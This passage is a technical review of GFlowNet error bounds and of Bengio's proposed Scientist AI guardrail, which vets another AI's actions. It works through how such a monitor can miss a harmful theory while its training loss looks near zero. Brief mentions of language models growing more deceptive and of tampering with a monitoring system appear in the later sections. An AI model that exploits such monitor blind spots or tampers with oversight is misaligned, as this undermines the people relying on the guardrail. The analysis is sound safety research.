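e^{-b}Z^*&\le Z\le e^{b}Z^* &&\text{after summing over all objects}\\
P(x)&\ge e^{-2b}\,\frac{R(x)}{Z^*} &&\text{after combining the two}
\end{aligned}$$

*Stable GFlowNets with Probabilistic Guarantees* (Lei, Shreekumar and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the loss never exceeds $b^2$, the sampler gives every object at least a fraction $e^{-2b}$ of its correct probability, and the total variation distance is at most $1-e^{-2b}$. This limit is 0.095 if the maximum loss is 0.0025, and 0.63 if the maximum loss is 0.25.

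When the loss is defined on single steps, errors can add up along a trajectory, so the bound becomes $1-e^{-2Lb}$, where $L$ is the maximum number of steps. With $L=20$ and $b=0.05$, the bound is 0.86.

This bound treats all steps alike, although an error early in construction sends more probability to the wrong objects. Suppose an object takes ten binary choices, each with a correct probability of 1/2, and the network gives one branch 1/4 instead. This mistake moves a quarter of all probability to the wrong objects if it occurs at the first choice, but only about 0.05% if it occurs at one of the 512 possible last choices. *Analyzing GFlowNets* (2024) reaches the same conclusion for tree-shaped problems in general.

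*When Do GFlowNets Learn the Right Distribution?* (da Silva, Alves and colleagues, 2025) derives a bound that depends on where in the network an imbalance occurs. It adds flow at one point in a perfectly balanced network and bounds the resulting total variation in terms of the target probability of the objects downstream. The bound describes how sensitive a balanced network is to this change, but does not limit the error of a network that was never balanced.

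A high loss proves little about overall accuracy. Suppose an object has a posterior probability of one in a million, and the network assigns it a millionth of that but is otherwise right. The total variation error is about a millionth, but the loss on that object is about 191. Lei and colleagues prove that the loss can be arbitrarily large even when total variation is tiny, so a spike in the loss during training doesn't necessarily mean the sampler is poor.

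### Replacing the worst error with an average

Developers see an average of the loss over training trajectories, not its maximum over all trajectories. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, prove a bound that uses the average. (Their first author is Rui Hu, a different person from the Hu of the language-model study.) It limits the symmetric KL divergence, which is the sum of the KL divergences in both orders, between the network's distribution over finished objects and the target:

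$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{network, target})+\mathrm{KL}(\text{target, network})\;\le\;c\,\sqrt{2\,C\,\mathcal{L}}$$

With $q(\tau)$ for the network's probability of a trajectory and $p(\tau)$ for the target probability, the symbols are:

- $\mathcal{L}=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\mu}[h(\tau)^2]$ is the expected loss. The distribution $\mu$ describes where the trajectories come from, such as the network's own samples, stored trajectories or a mixture. The factor of ½ is a convention that the earlier formulas leave out.
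- $c=\sum_\tau|q(\tau)-p(\tau)|$ is the total disagreement between network and target, which is at most 2.
- $\nu(\tau)=|q(\tau)-p(\tau)|/c$ is the share of that disagreement on one trajectory.
- $C=\max_\tau \nu(\tau)/\mu(\tau)$ is the coverage ratio. It is large if $\mu$ rarely produces the trajectories on which network and target disagree, and infinite if it never produces one of them.

The proof takes five steps:

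$$\begin{aligned}
\text{symmetric KL}&\le\sum_\tau\big(q(\tau)-p(\tau)\big)\ln\frac{q(\tau)}{p(\tau)} &&\text{merging trajectories cannot raise a KL}\\
&=\sum_\tau\big(q(\tau)-p(\tau)\big)\,h(\tau) &&\text{the error in } \ln Z \text{ cancels}\\
&\le c\,\sum_\tau\nu(\tau)\,|h(\tau)| &&\text{by the definition of } \nu\\
&\le c\,\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_\tau\nu(\tau)\,h(\tau)^2} &&\text{by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality}\\
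&\le c\,\sqrt{C\,\textstyle\sum_\tau\mu(\tau)\,h(\tau)^2} &&\text{because } \nu\le C\mu
\end{aligned}$$

The last sum is $2\mathcal{L}$. The second step works because $\ln(q/p)$ differs from $h$ only by a constant, and the differences $q-p$ sum to zero. The bound therefore holds no matter how wrong the learned total reward is. Hu and colleagues prove the same result for losses on steps and states, where $c$ can be larger than 2 because a trajectory contains many steps.

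*Generalization and Distributed Learning of GFlowNets* (da Silva, Souza and colleagues, 2025) already gave a similar bound. It limits total variation in terms of an average squared log ratio and a factor for the mismatch between distributions, but the ratio uses normalized target probabilities, which require the true total reward.

The 2026 theorem also implies a limit on total variation. For complete trajectories, $c$ is twice the total variation between $q$ and $p$, so Pinsker's inequality in both orders makes the sum in the proof's first line at least $c^2$. Comparing this with the last line gives $c\le\sqrt{2C\mathcal{L}}$, and hence

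$$\text{total variation}\;\le\;\sqrt{\frac{C\,\mathcal{L}}{2}}$$

To guarantee a total variation of at most 0.05, the product of the coverage ratio and the loss must be at most 0.005. The loss can therefore be as high as 0.005 if the ratio is 1, but only 5 × 10⁻⁹ if the ratio is a million.

### A missed mode with almost no loss

Suppose there are two hypotheses, each with a reward of 0.5 and a posterior probability of 0.5, and one trajectory leads to each. A frozen sampler gives the second hypothesis a probability of 10⁻⁹. Its learned estimate of the total reward is 0.5, half the true value.

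On the first hypothesis, the learned total times the forward probability is almost exactly 0.5, which matches the reward, and the log error is about −10⁻⁹. On the second, the log error is ln 10⁻⁹, or −20.7. Averaged over the sampler's own draws, the expected loss is

$$\mathcal{L}\approx\tfrac12\times10^{-9}\times20.7^2\approx2.1\times10^{-7}$$

Yet the total variation distance is about 0.5 and the symmetric KL is about 10.4 nats. The total disagreement $c$ is 1, half of it on each hypothesis, so the coverage ratio is 0.5/10⁻⁹ = 5 × 10⁸. The theorem's bound is therefore √(2 × 5 × 10⁸ × 2.1 × 10⁻⁷), or about 14.7 nats. The bound is correct and reasonably tight, but calculating it requires already knowing about the second hypothesis.

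A developer would probably measure an even smaller loss, because the whole 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ comes from a hypothesis that appears once in a billion draws. A million draws would almost certainly contain only the first hypothesis, on which the loss is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. The theorem concerns the expected loss, and Hu and colleagues warn that good coverage alone does not justify replacing it with a measured average.

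The sampler's loss is low only because its total reward is wrong. With the correct total of 1, the same sampler would have a log error of ln 2 on nearly every draw and an average loss of 0.24. But training fits the total to the objects that the network generates, so the loss falls to almost zero without the network ever generating the second hypothesis. According to the abstract of *Convergences guarantees of GFlowNets*, the quantity that trajectory balance minimizes is an upper bound on the KL divergence from the target. That bound cannot hold for a loss averaged over the network's own draws unless a further condition rules out cases like this one.

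Other sources of trajectories would give very different losses for the same frozen sampler.

| Source of trajectories | Expected loss | Coverage ratio | Bound on symmetric KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sampler's own draws | 0.0000002 | 500,000,000 | 14.7 nats |
| 99% own draws, 1% chosen uniformly | 1.07 | 100 | 14.7 nats |
| Half from each hypothesis | 107 | 1 | 14.7 nats |

Even 1% of random draws makes the fault obvious here, but only because there are just two hypotheses to choose from.

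Lei and colleagues' experiments appear to include a real case of samplers confined to one high-reward region. The task was a four-dimensional grid with 32 cells along each side and high rewards near its 16 corners. They measured error as the sum of the absolute differences between each cell's sampling frequency and its target probability, which can be at most 2. A sampler confined to a single corner region would score 2 × 15/16 = 1.875. Networks trained with trajectory balance scored 1.875 on average over five runs, with a standard deviation of 0.000. Their training losses also had fewer spikes than on a grid with 16 cells along each side, which Lei and colleagues attribute to the networks rarely reaching different high-reward regions.

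### What longer training guarantees

Hu and colleagues also prove how fast the error falls during training. After $T$ steps, the expected symmetric KL of the final network is at most of order

$$\bar\epsilon+\frac{1}{\sqrt{T}}$$

Quadrupling the number of steps halves the second term, which covers the error from stopping early. The first term does not depend on $T$.

The term $\bar\epsilon$ is an upper bound on the part of the errors that no small change to the weights would reduce, and it must hold throughout training. Suppose a network has log errors of +1 and −1 on two trajectories that it trains on equally often, and its only adjustable weight raises or lowers both errors by the same amount. Raising them makes the first worse as fast as it makes the second better, so the gradient is zero and training stops with the loss still at 0.5.

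For a table with a separate entry for every step, $\bar\epsilon$ is zero, but large problems need a network that shares weights. Some networks cannot represent the target with any weights, which is a separate limit from $\bar\epsilon$, since $\bar\epsilon$ concerns small changes from the current weights. Da Silva, Alves and colleagues show that the limits of graph neural networks, a common choice for problems about graphs, determine which distributions a GFlowNet can approximate, so some imbalance may be inevitable.

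The rate depends on several assumptions. The loss must be smooth, and the size of the training steps must shrink in proportion to $1/t$. The more demanding conditions are:

- **Coverage.** The coverage ratio must stay below a fixed limit throughout training.
- **Conditioning.** Any change of weights that affects the errors on training trajectories must affect them by an appreciable amount. Formally, the nonzero eigenvalues of a matrix built from the derivatives of $h$ must all be at least some positive number $\lambda$.
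- **Controlled drift.** If the network supplies its own training trajectories, each update also changes which errors the loss counts. This side effect must be small enough to leave net progress. A separately trained backward policy has to settle down too, with changes that shrink at least as fast as $t^{-3/2}$ to preserve the rate.

Hu and colleagues say that all three need further verification in practice, particularly for neural networks. The sampler in the two-hypothesis example shows how the second can fail. If it uses a table with one entry for the odds between the hypotheses and one for the log of the total reward, $\bar\epsilon$ is zero. On the sampler's own draws, the gradient is only about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so training appears to have converged. But $\lambda$ is about 10⁻⁹, and the bound contains the gradient divided by $\lambda$, a ratio of about 30. A gradient close to zero is reassuring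 only if $\lambda$ is much larger than the gradient.

The theorem also leaves the constants in front of both terms unspecified, so it describes how the error shrinks as $T$ grows but gives no numerical guarantee for a particular network, such as one stopped after a million steps. It is still much more informative than a purely asymptotic guarantee.

The earlier paper *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (Yu, 2025) gives rates for a different quantity, the smallest squared gradient seen during training. It falls at least as fast as $T^{-1/2}$ for one loss on states and $T^{-1/3}$ for one loss on steps. The smallest gradient may belong to an intermediate network that the developer did not keep, and the previous example showed that a small gradient can mean little. Hu and colleagues add that Yu's losses are not the squared log ratios that developers normally use, so the rates do not apply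 to those.

Yu also estimates how many training trajectories are needed for an error of $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$:

$$N=O\!\left(\frac{D\,\ln(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}\right),\qquad D=\max_\tau\frac{p(\tau)}{\mu(\tau)}$$

In the two-hypothesis example, $D$ is 5 × 10⁸, the same as the coverage ratio. A second estimate is proportional to the number of states, so it is useless for the more than 10²² graphs on eleven variables. It also assumes that every state's chance of appearing in a training trajectory is at least some fixed fraction of an equal share. This is a strong assumption for a network that has missed a mode, because the network hardly ever visits the states in that mode, though Yu calls assumptions of this kind quite mild.

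### Monitoring total variation

Lei and colleagues propose estimating an upper bound on total variation during training. Their certificate uses two sets of trajectories. The network generates one set. For the other, the developer draws finished objects from the target and uses the backward policy to take them apart. The second set can reveal missed modes because it does not depend on what the network tends to generate.

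Anyone who can sample from the target has little need for the network. Lei and colleagues could sample from it for trees and grids, where the exact target was known. For harder problems, their algorithm stores the highest-reward objects found so far, samples from them in proportion to reward, and computes a limit once the list stops changing. That limit applies only to trajectories that end in stored objects. If the list held only the first of the two hypotheses, the limit would look excellent even though the sampler missed half of the posterior.

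On the trees, the estimated limit stayed just above the true total variation. On the grids, it followed the measured error but exceeded it by more as the task got harder. The hardest task was designing 14-letter RNA strings. The list held 10,000 of the 268,435,456 possible strings, or 0.004%. The rewards were sharply peaked, so these strings may have accounted for much of the target probability, but the certificate does not establish how much. In 100,000 draws, the final sampler found about 704 of 8,967 high-reward modes, compared with 592 for standard trajectory balance.

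Comparing samples directly with a known target is a poor alternative on large problems. On the grid with 32 cells a side, the best network had a measured error of 0.663 with 100,000 draws. An exact sampler would have an error of roughly 0.6 with the same number of draws, because many high-reward cells would by chance appear too often or not at all. Most of the measured error was therefore sampling noise. This is a reason to prefer a bound calculated from the network's probabilities, since that bound was still informative with 1,000 trajectories.

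Da Silva, Alves and colleagues propose a diagnostic that checks whether the network is consistent with the rewards on small parts of the problem. In their experiments, it was a better guide to correctness than popular evaluation methods. It too fails to detect the missing objects if none of the selected parts contains them.

Better exploration improves coverage itself. *Avoid What You Know* (2026) trains a second GFlowNet to supply trajectories, and penalizes it for visiting trajectories to which the first assigns more than $\alpha$ times the correct probability. The test for over-representation uses the first network's learned total reward, which is half the true total in the two-hypothesis example. The over-represented hypothesis therefore looks correctly represented, and the penalty does not apply if $\alpha$ is 1 or more. The second network would then have to find the missing hypothesis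 through its ordinary training.

### What a developer or an outsider can compute

The table is for an outside examiner who has the frozen weights and can compute the reward of any object. An examiner who has only the network's samples cannot compute any of the quantities in it, because they all require the network's probabilities or its training record.

| Result | Developer | Outside examiner | Out of reach for both on large problems |
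|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-error bound (Lei and colleagues) | Largest error on trajectories tried | The same | Largest error on all trajectories |
| Average-loss bound (Hu and colleagues) | Estimated training loss | Estimated loss on trajectories from any chosen source | Total disagreement and coverage ratio |
| Finite-time rate (Hu and colleagues) | Number of steps, estimated gradients | Neither, without the training record | Coverage ratio, and $\bar\epsilon$ and $\lambda$ for the whole run |
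| Total variation certificate (Lei and colleagues) | Limit for stored objects | Limit for objects the examiner has | Limit for the whole target |
| Imbalance bound (da Silva and colleagues) | Flows in the trained network | The same, if the weights include them | Target probability downstream of an error |
| Sample size (Yu) | Number of training trajectories | Nothing from the weights alone | Largest ratio of target to training probability |

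The average-loss bound holds for any distribution $\mu$, including one not used in training. An examiner can therefore collect hypotheses from an independent method, build trajectories backwards from them, and measure the network's loss on those trajectories. The gravitational-wave check likewise started from a standard program's samples. In the two-hypothesis example, a single trajectory ending in the second hypothesis would reveal a log error of 20.7, but only if the independent method had found that hypothesis.

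## The 2024–2025 Scientist AI argument: more computation brings better probabilities

A missed mode would matter much more if people relied on the network to decide which actions are safe. Yoshua Bengio, who helped develop DAG-GFlowNet, wants to use such networks for this purpose. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose the Scientist AI, a system that would estimate the probabilities of statements and pursue no goals of its own. They argue that its answers would approach the exact Bayesian probabilities as developers use more computation to train it.

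### A world model and an inference machine

The design has two parts. The first, the world model, generates theories that explain the observed data, ideally sampling each with a probability equal to its posterior probability. A theory is a set of statements about causes and effects. Its prior probability halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so a theory ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

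The second part, the inference machine, is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer and returns the posterior predictive probability of that answer. It keeps no memory between questions. It trains mostly on synthetic examples from the world model.

Bengio and colleagues separate the two parts because the rules of a system are often much simpler than the skill of applying them. The rules of Go fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, and AlphaGo became superhuman by training on games generated from the rules. Similarly, a developer would need only enough real data to identify the leading theories, and could then use those theories to generate more training examples.

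One proposed use of the Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks another AI system's actions before they take effect. It estimates the probability that an action would cause harm, allowing for different interpretations of the safety rules, and blocks the action if the probability exceeds a threshold. In the short term, the researchers would fine-tune an existing language model to do this. The convergence argument applies to the long-term version, which would be trained from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that these methods have so far been used only for theories in narrow domains, with networks much smaller than today's largest models.

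### The case for averaging

Ordinary training rewards a network for fitting the data, which it can do with a single good explanation. Suppose two theories are equally probable given the data, and only one predicts that an action will kill people. A network that learns only the other theory predicts no deaths, whereas averaging over both theories gives a 50% probability of deaths.

More data will not always settle a disagreement between causal theories. In his 2024 essay *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, Bengio points out that several theories can remain compatible with even an infinite amount of observational data. Averaging over theories avoids overconfidence in one of them, but only if the network has found the others.

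### Why more computation should help

The first version of the argument was bolder. In his 2023 essay *AI Scientists*, Bengio wrote that larger networks trained for longer are "guaranteed" to converge to the Bayesian answers. He also wrote that blocking actions above a tiny probability of major harm would give a quantitative guarantee, an aim he repeated that December in a talk, *Towards Quantitative Safety Guarantees and Alignment*. The 2025 paper calls the guarantee asymptotic and argues for it without equations. Its reasoning has five steps:

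1. Some training losses, such as the GFlowNet balance loss, reach their minimum of zero only when the network gives exactly the desired probabilities.
2. Those probabilities are unique, so the network has only one correct answer to each question.
3. The training examples are synthetic, so developers can generate as many as they like and measure the network's error on each.
4. A shortage of data therefore doesn't limit how closely the network approximates the posterior. Only computation does, through the size of the network and the number of examples.
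5. More computation brings the network closer to the correct probabilities.

Bengio and colleagues contrast this with current language models, which they see becoming more deceptive with more computation. If their argument holds, a more powerful Scientist AI would also be safer.

The second step of the argument has one exception. A conditional probability is a ratio, and if the condition has probability zero, the ratio is 0/0 and any answer satisfies the training objective. The proposed guardrail would reject contradictory questions and some extremely improbable ones. Finite training extends the exception to rare conditions. If a condition appears once in a billion training examples, its correct answer is unique, but training barely influences the network's answer.

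### A unique optimum does not describe a training run

The first two steps show what the best possible network is, but not how close training will get to it. Training can stop improving well short of the optimum, as it did for the networks stuck on the prior and for the GFlowNet on one of the DNA tasks.

A unique optimum also doesn't determine the rate of improvement. Suppose one training example in a billion would reveal an important theory. A run of a million examples has a 0.1% chance of including such an example, and doubling the run raises the chance to 0.2%. Nearly every developer who doubled the computation would see no change in the relevant answers and could take that as a sign of convergence.

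Accuracy also need not improve steadily on each question. As in the example of two inputs that share one network output, a guardrail could become more accurate on average while becoming less accurate about one dangerous action. The 2025 paper's claim that more computation "reliably improves accuracy" is therefore stronger than its argument supports.

### Synthetic data come from an imperfect world model

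Developers with unlimited synthetic data can avoid the overfitting that hurt the image encoders, because they can always train on fresh examples. They can also generate many examples of dangerous situations that are rare in real data.

But the synthetic examples reflect only the theories that the world model generates. If the world model misses a theory, even a perfectly trained inference machine will miss it. The inference machine converges to the world model's predictions, so its answers are correct only if the world model has also converged.

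The world model may in turn depend on the inference machine. Training the world model requires the likelihood of the data under each theory. If a theory describes only part of the world, calculating that likelihood means summing over everything the theory leaves out. Bengio and colleagues suggest that the inference machine could estimate these likelihoods. They expect it to underestimate them for theories whose consequences are hard to calculate, which they see as a benefit because theories are more useful when people can compute with them. For example, quantum physics is more general than chemistry, but chemists' approximations are more useful for large molecules because they are easier to compute with.

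The same effect can hide a danger. If the inference machine underestimates a theory's log likelihood by 10 nats, the theory's odds fall by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a posterior probability of 1% into about 0.00005%. The world model could match this distorted target exactly, so a balance loss of zero on every trajectory would no longer imply the exact posterior. More computation should reduce the distortion, but the 2025 paper does not prove that two networks trained on each other's outputs converge together.

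### What the researchers concede

Bengio and colleagues say that finite training can miss a good theory, or find it but get its details or probability slightly wrong. They compare learning the posterior to mapping every mountain in the world with poor eyesight and an altimeter. Patterns in the terrain suggest where to look, but only visiting every point would guarantee that no mountain is missing. They say that searching theories this thoroughly would take an infeasible amount of computation. Getting a theory slightly wrong is like finding a mountain but measuring its shape badly.

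The first concession greatly weakens the convergence argument. The error vanishes in the limit of infinite computation, but the researchers accept that no real training run can rule out a missed mode.

In 2024, Bengio had already called missed modes the serious danger, because they make the network confidently wrong about harm and sampling from the network does not reveal them. He was less worried about spurious modes, which are false theories that the network rates as plausible, since they would mostly make a guardrail too cautious. This holds if the guardrail uses the plausible theory that predicts the most harm. If it averages over theories instead, a false theory that predicts no harm lowers the estimated probability of harm and makes the guardrail less cautious.

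### Two theories and one action

Suppose only two theories are compatible with the data. Theory A has a posterior probability of 0.99 and predicts that an action is harmless. Theory B has a posterior probability of 0.01 and predicts that the action will certainly cause harm. The trained network gives B a probability of only 10⁻⁹.

| Guardrail rule | With the exact posterior | With the network |
|---|---|---|
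| Use the most probable theory | Harm probability 0, allow | Harm probability 0, allow |
| Average over theories and block above 0.001 | Harm probability 0.01, block | Harm probability 10⁻⁹, allow |
| Use the worst theory with a probability above 0.001 | Harm probability 1, block | Harm probability 0, allow |

The last rule is the most cautious of the three, but its caution doesn't help if the network gives B too little probability to count.

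The guardrail allows an action with a 1% probability of harm, even though the network's error is small by standard measures. The total variation distance between network and posterior is 0.01, KL(network, posterior) is 0.01 nats, and KL(posterior, network) is 0.15 nats. If the network is a GFlowNet whose learned total reward fits A, its balance loss averages less than a millionth over its own samples. All of these results are better than those for most of the trained networks described so far.

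### Which remedies would find theory B

Bengio and colleagues suggest addressing missed modes by giving the network all existing scientific theories as hypotheses to evaluate. If someone has already proposed B, the developer can multiply its prior by its likelihood and find that it is 99 times less probable than A, not a billion times less. Bengio argues that the network could then miss only theories that humans also miss.

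That is probably too optimistic. A theory about a particular action may combine a known chemical reaction, a known valve fault and an unusually hot day. Each piece may appear in the scientific literature without anyone having combined them, and there are far too many combinations to list. The network could also read the right theory and still underestimate how likely it is. The claim in the 2025 paper is only that developers' neglect of existing science would not cause the network to miss a theory.

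The researchers propose confidence intervals for errors around theories that the network has found. They call this uncertainty "computational uncertainty" because more computation would reduce it without new data. If the network estimates a harm probability of 0.0005 with an interval from 0.0001 to 0.002, a guardrail with a limit of 0.001 can use the upper end and block the action.

Such an interval would probably not help with theory B. One method they cite, conformal prediction, sets the width of the intervals using the network's errors on held-out examples. If those examples come from a world model that has missed B, practically none of them will involve B, and the interval around 10⁻⁹ will be narrow. Even if the interval extended to a thousand times that estimate, its upper end would be one in a million, far below the limit.

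A stricter threshold has the same weakness. The guardrail would block the action on the network's own estimate only if the threshold were below one in a billion. Almost any useful action is more likely than that to cause harm, so the guardrail would block nearly everything.

Reasoning at run time is more promising, because a search focused on one action can be much more thorough than training on all possible questions. Bengio proposes querying the network for the theories that would be probable if the action did cause harm. Theory A rules out harm, so only B remains, even if the network had given B a probability of 10⁻⁹. The guardrail can then calculate B's prior and likelihood and correct the error.

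This works less well if other theories make up most of the sample. If A gave harm a one-in-a-million chance instead of zero, only about one in 1,000 of the sampled theories would be B. It also requires the network to apply the condition correctly. Bengio expects the same network to answer both kinds of question, and warns that a mode missing from one answer would be missing from the other.

The version in the 2025 paper is less suited to this problem because it searches for short explanations that reduce the uncertainty in the network's answer. If the network has missed B, its answer already has little uncertainty, and finding B would increase it. A search that rewards only lower uncertainty could therefore avoid the explanation that the guardrail needs.

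Bengio also suggests sampling from a more exploratory network during training, as GFlowNet developers do. This makes finding theory B more likely but doesn't guarantee it. The 2025 paper proposes using a second Scientist AI to check the first, but both may miss the same theory if developers train them the same way.

### Harm bounds for an exact posterior

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, proves conditions under which a guardrail based on the worst plausible theory would be safe. It assumes that one of the theories is correct, but that we don't know which. If most of the theories are wrong about a danger, a majority vote will not protect anyone, but the highest estimate of harm among them can never be below the correct theory's estimate. The guardrail has to take into account how plausible each theory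 is to avoid following absurd ones.

The theorems assume a finite or countably infinite list of theories that includes the true theory with a prior probability above zero. The first theorem covers independent observations from a fixed distribution and requires every theory on the list to predict a different distribution. Under these conditions, the posterior probability of the true theory approaches 1 as data accumulate, and after some finite number of observations it stays above that of every other theory.

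Write $\pi$ for a theory's posterior probability and $h$ for the probability of harm under that theory. The guardrail picks the theory with the largest product $\pi h$. With a tilde for this cautious theory and a star for the true one,

$$\tilde\pi\,\tilde h\ge\pi^*h^*\quad\text{and}\quad\tilde\pi\le\pi^*\quad\text{imply}\quad\tilde h\ge h^*$$

So once the true theory is the most probable one, the cautious theory never understates the harm.

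The theorem does not give the number of observations that takes. Suppose B is true but still has a posterior probability of 0.01, and A now gives a harm probability of 0.02. Multiplying each theory's posterior by its harm probability gives 0.0198 for A and 0.01 for B, so the guardrail picks A and reports a 2% risk when harm is certain. On average, each observation raises the log odds of the true theory over a rival by KL(truth, rival). If that is 0.001 nats, moving from even odds to 1,000 to 1 takes about 6,900 observations.

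The second result also covers dependent observations, such as those of an agent whose actions affect what it sees next. Here the true theory's posterior may never approach 1, but it is unlikely to become very small. If the theory is true, the reciprocal of its posterior does not rise on average. Bengio and colleagues compare it to a stock that nobody can expect to profit from holding. The chance that such a stock ever reaches 20 times its starting price is at most 1 in 20, because otherwise an investor could profit by waiting for that price. In general, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

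$$\text{posterior of the true theory}\;\ge\;\delta\times\text{its prior, at all times}$$

The guardrail ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined posterior of that theory and all theories ranked above it. It then uses the highest harm probability among the theories it keeps. If $\alpha$ is smaller than $\delta$ times the true theory's prior, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the guardrail always keeps the true theory and never underestimates the probability of harm. For a prior of 0.1 and $\delta=0.05$, this condition requires $\alpha$ to be below 0.005.

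This rule also helps when data alone cannot distinguish between two theories of harm. One theory may define harm as what actually happens and the other as what a monitoring system records. Both make the same predictions while the monitor works, so no observation favours either. With a small enough $\alpha$, the guardrail is very likely to keep both theories, so it can treat tampering with the monitor as harmful before anyone has tried it.

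Both theorems assume the exact posterior. Bengio and colleagues list the effect of a network's errors as an open problem and say that approximating the set of theories to keep is much harder than approximating the posterior alone.

If the network never gives a theory less than $1/k$ of its exact posterior probability, then it gives the true theory at least $\delta$ times that theory's prior divided by $k$, so dividing $\alpha$ by $k$ restores the guarantee. In the example, the network gives B a probability of 10⁻⁹ instead of 0.01, so $k$ is at least ten million, and an $\alpha$ of 0.001 would have to become 10⁻¹⁰ or less. Nobody can measure $k$ on a large problem because, like the largest error in the GFlowNet bounds, it depends on theories that the network may never have generated.

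### An exploding slot machine

Bengio and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features raise the average reward. Individual rewards vary randomly around that average. If a reward exceeds a fixed limit, the machine explodes and the episode ends, so an agent that seeks high rewards also risks an explosion. An episode lasts at most 25 turns, and the researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

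With a strict limit on the probability of an explosion, a guardrail with access to the hidden list prevented nearly all explosions. With a limit of 10% per action, even this guardrail allowed many, because small risks add up over a long series of actions. An agent that took a 10% risk on all 25 turns would have a 93% chance of an explosion.

The guardrail that averaged over theories also prevented explosions when its limit was strict, but allowed many when it was looser. The worst-theory guardrail depended heavily on $\alpha$. When $\alpha$ was near 0, it rejected almost every action, so the agent survived but earned little reward. Explosions were frequent when $\alpha$ was near 1 because the guardrail rejected few actions. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as averaging, so the experiment does not show that the more elaborate worst-theory rule is better in practice.

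The researchers also checked how often the worst-theory estimate was at least as high as the true risk. This happened more often than the theorem guarantees, but for large $\alpha$ the successes came mainly from actions that were not very dangerous. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimate was usually too low. The guarantee is weak here because all 1,024 possible hidden lists have the same prior, which makes the guaranteed success rate only $1-1024\alpha$. That bound is zero or less once $\alpha$ reaches about 0.001.

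A computer can update 1,024 probabilities exactly, so the experiment tests the guardrail rules without any inference gap. It gives no evidence about a guardrail that relies on a trained network.

### Criticism and replies

*A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an online note about these theorems, calls the results genuine but objects to the assumption that the true theory is on the system's list. Checking that assumption requires knowing that the system's theories describe the world well enough to predict harm, which is much of what the guarantee was supposed to provide. The note adds that the guarantee has no approximate version if the assumption fails.

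Bengio and colleagues partly address the case where the true theory is not on the list. For independent data, the posterior then concentrates on the listed theories closest to the true one in KL divergence. But a theory can predict most observations well and still be wrong about a rare disaster, so the objection to the harm bound still applies.

Another objection in the note is that the proofs require a countable list. Bengio's essay suggests an answer to both objections, which is to allow every computer program as a hypothesis. The set of all programs is countable, and if some program can describe the world, the true theory is on the list with a positive prior.

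The guarantee requires an impractically small $\alpha$. Under a prior that halves with every bit, a theory 1,000 bits long (about 125 characters of text) has a prior of roughly 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. With $\delta=0.05$, $\alpha$ must then be below about 5 × 10⁻³⁰³. The guardrail would have to take into account almost every theory that the data do not rule out, and some of those would predict harm from nearly any action. Bengio and colleagues list overcaution as another open problem. They suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless behaviour, and that future bounds might need only partial theories of the world.

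Another criticism is that a system unable to act will never learn what causes what. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that correlations alone cannot identify the correct causal theory without further assumptions or experiments. One commenter replied that useful assumptions are easy to find, since causes generally precede effects and people are usually right when they describe causes. The response was that a system built this way would only index human knowledge and not be a scientist.

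This criticism is about the data more than the network's accuracy. The Scientist AI could learn from experiments people have already done, and Bengio and colleagues want it to propose new ones for people to carry out. Where the data leave the direction of cause and effect open, the exact posterior keeps both possibilities, which is why the researchers want to average over theories. But each unresolved question also gives the network more theories to find and more modes it can miss.

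## The 2026 safety argument for the Scientist AI Predictor

In June 2025, Bengio founded LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to build the Scientist AI. A year later, a team he leads published a formal safety case for its central network, the Predictor, which takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The safety case's accuracy argument holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation, but its safety argument applies at every step of training, including the one at which a developer stops. The two arguments rest on different assumptions, and the main safety theorem doesn't require the Predictor to come close to the posterior. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the release, nevertheless presents accuracy and safety as reinforcing each other.

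### A dataset of facts and quotations

According to LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor's training data records direct measurements, the outputs of executed code and proven mathematical results as facts, and everything else as a statement that a certain source made at a certain time. If a flat-earth website claims that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards, the dataset records only that the website made this claim. Whether the claim is true is a hidden variable, and the Predictor has to estimate its probability from the rest of the data. LawZero expects this to remove the incentive to imitate what people write, including their goals and deceptions.

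A second network, the Explainer, proposes hidden statements that might account for a record, and the Predictor estimates how probable they are. When the record is a claim, the proposals must include the truth of the claim. At run time, the system can generate several sets of proposals and average the answers.

The safety argument requires a training loss that is zero only if every answer equals the posterior and that gives some minimum weight to questions about harm, but it doesn't specify a particular loss.

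### When confidence counts as a failure

Write $Q$ for the Predictor's answer to a query and $P_n$ for the exact posterior probability given a dataset of $n$ records. The accuracy argument pays special attention to queries on which the Predictor is nearly certain and the posterior is not. For a chosen level $\rho$ between 0 and 1, a query is a failure if

$$Q<\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P_n>\rho,\qquad\text{or}\qquad Q>1-\tfrac{\rho}{2}\ \text{ and }\ P_n<1-\rho$$

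With $\rho=0.1$, the Predictor fails if it assigns harm a probability below 5% when the exact value is above 10%. An answer of 6% would not be a failure, even if the exact value were 90%. The Predictor is epistemically cautious if, for every level $\rho$, the share of failures among the queries it receives in use shrinks to zero as training continues.

Checking only one level can miss a serious mistake. The network in the earlier example put the probability of harm at 10⁻⁹ when the exact value was 0.01. This error does not count as a failure at $\rho=0.1$, because the exact value is below 0.1. It counts only at levels below 0.01.

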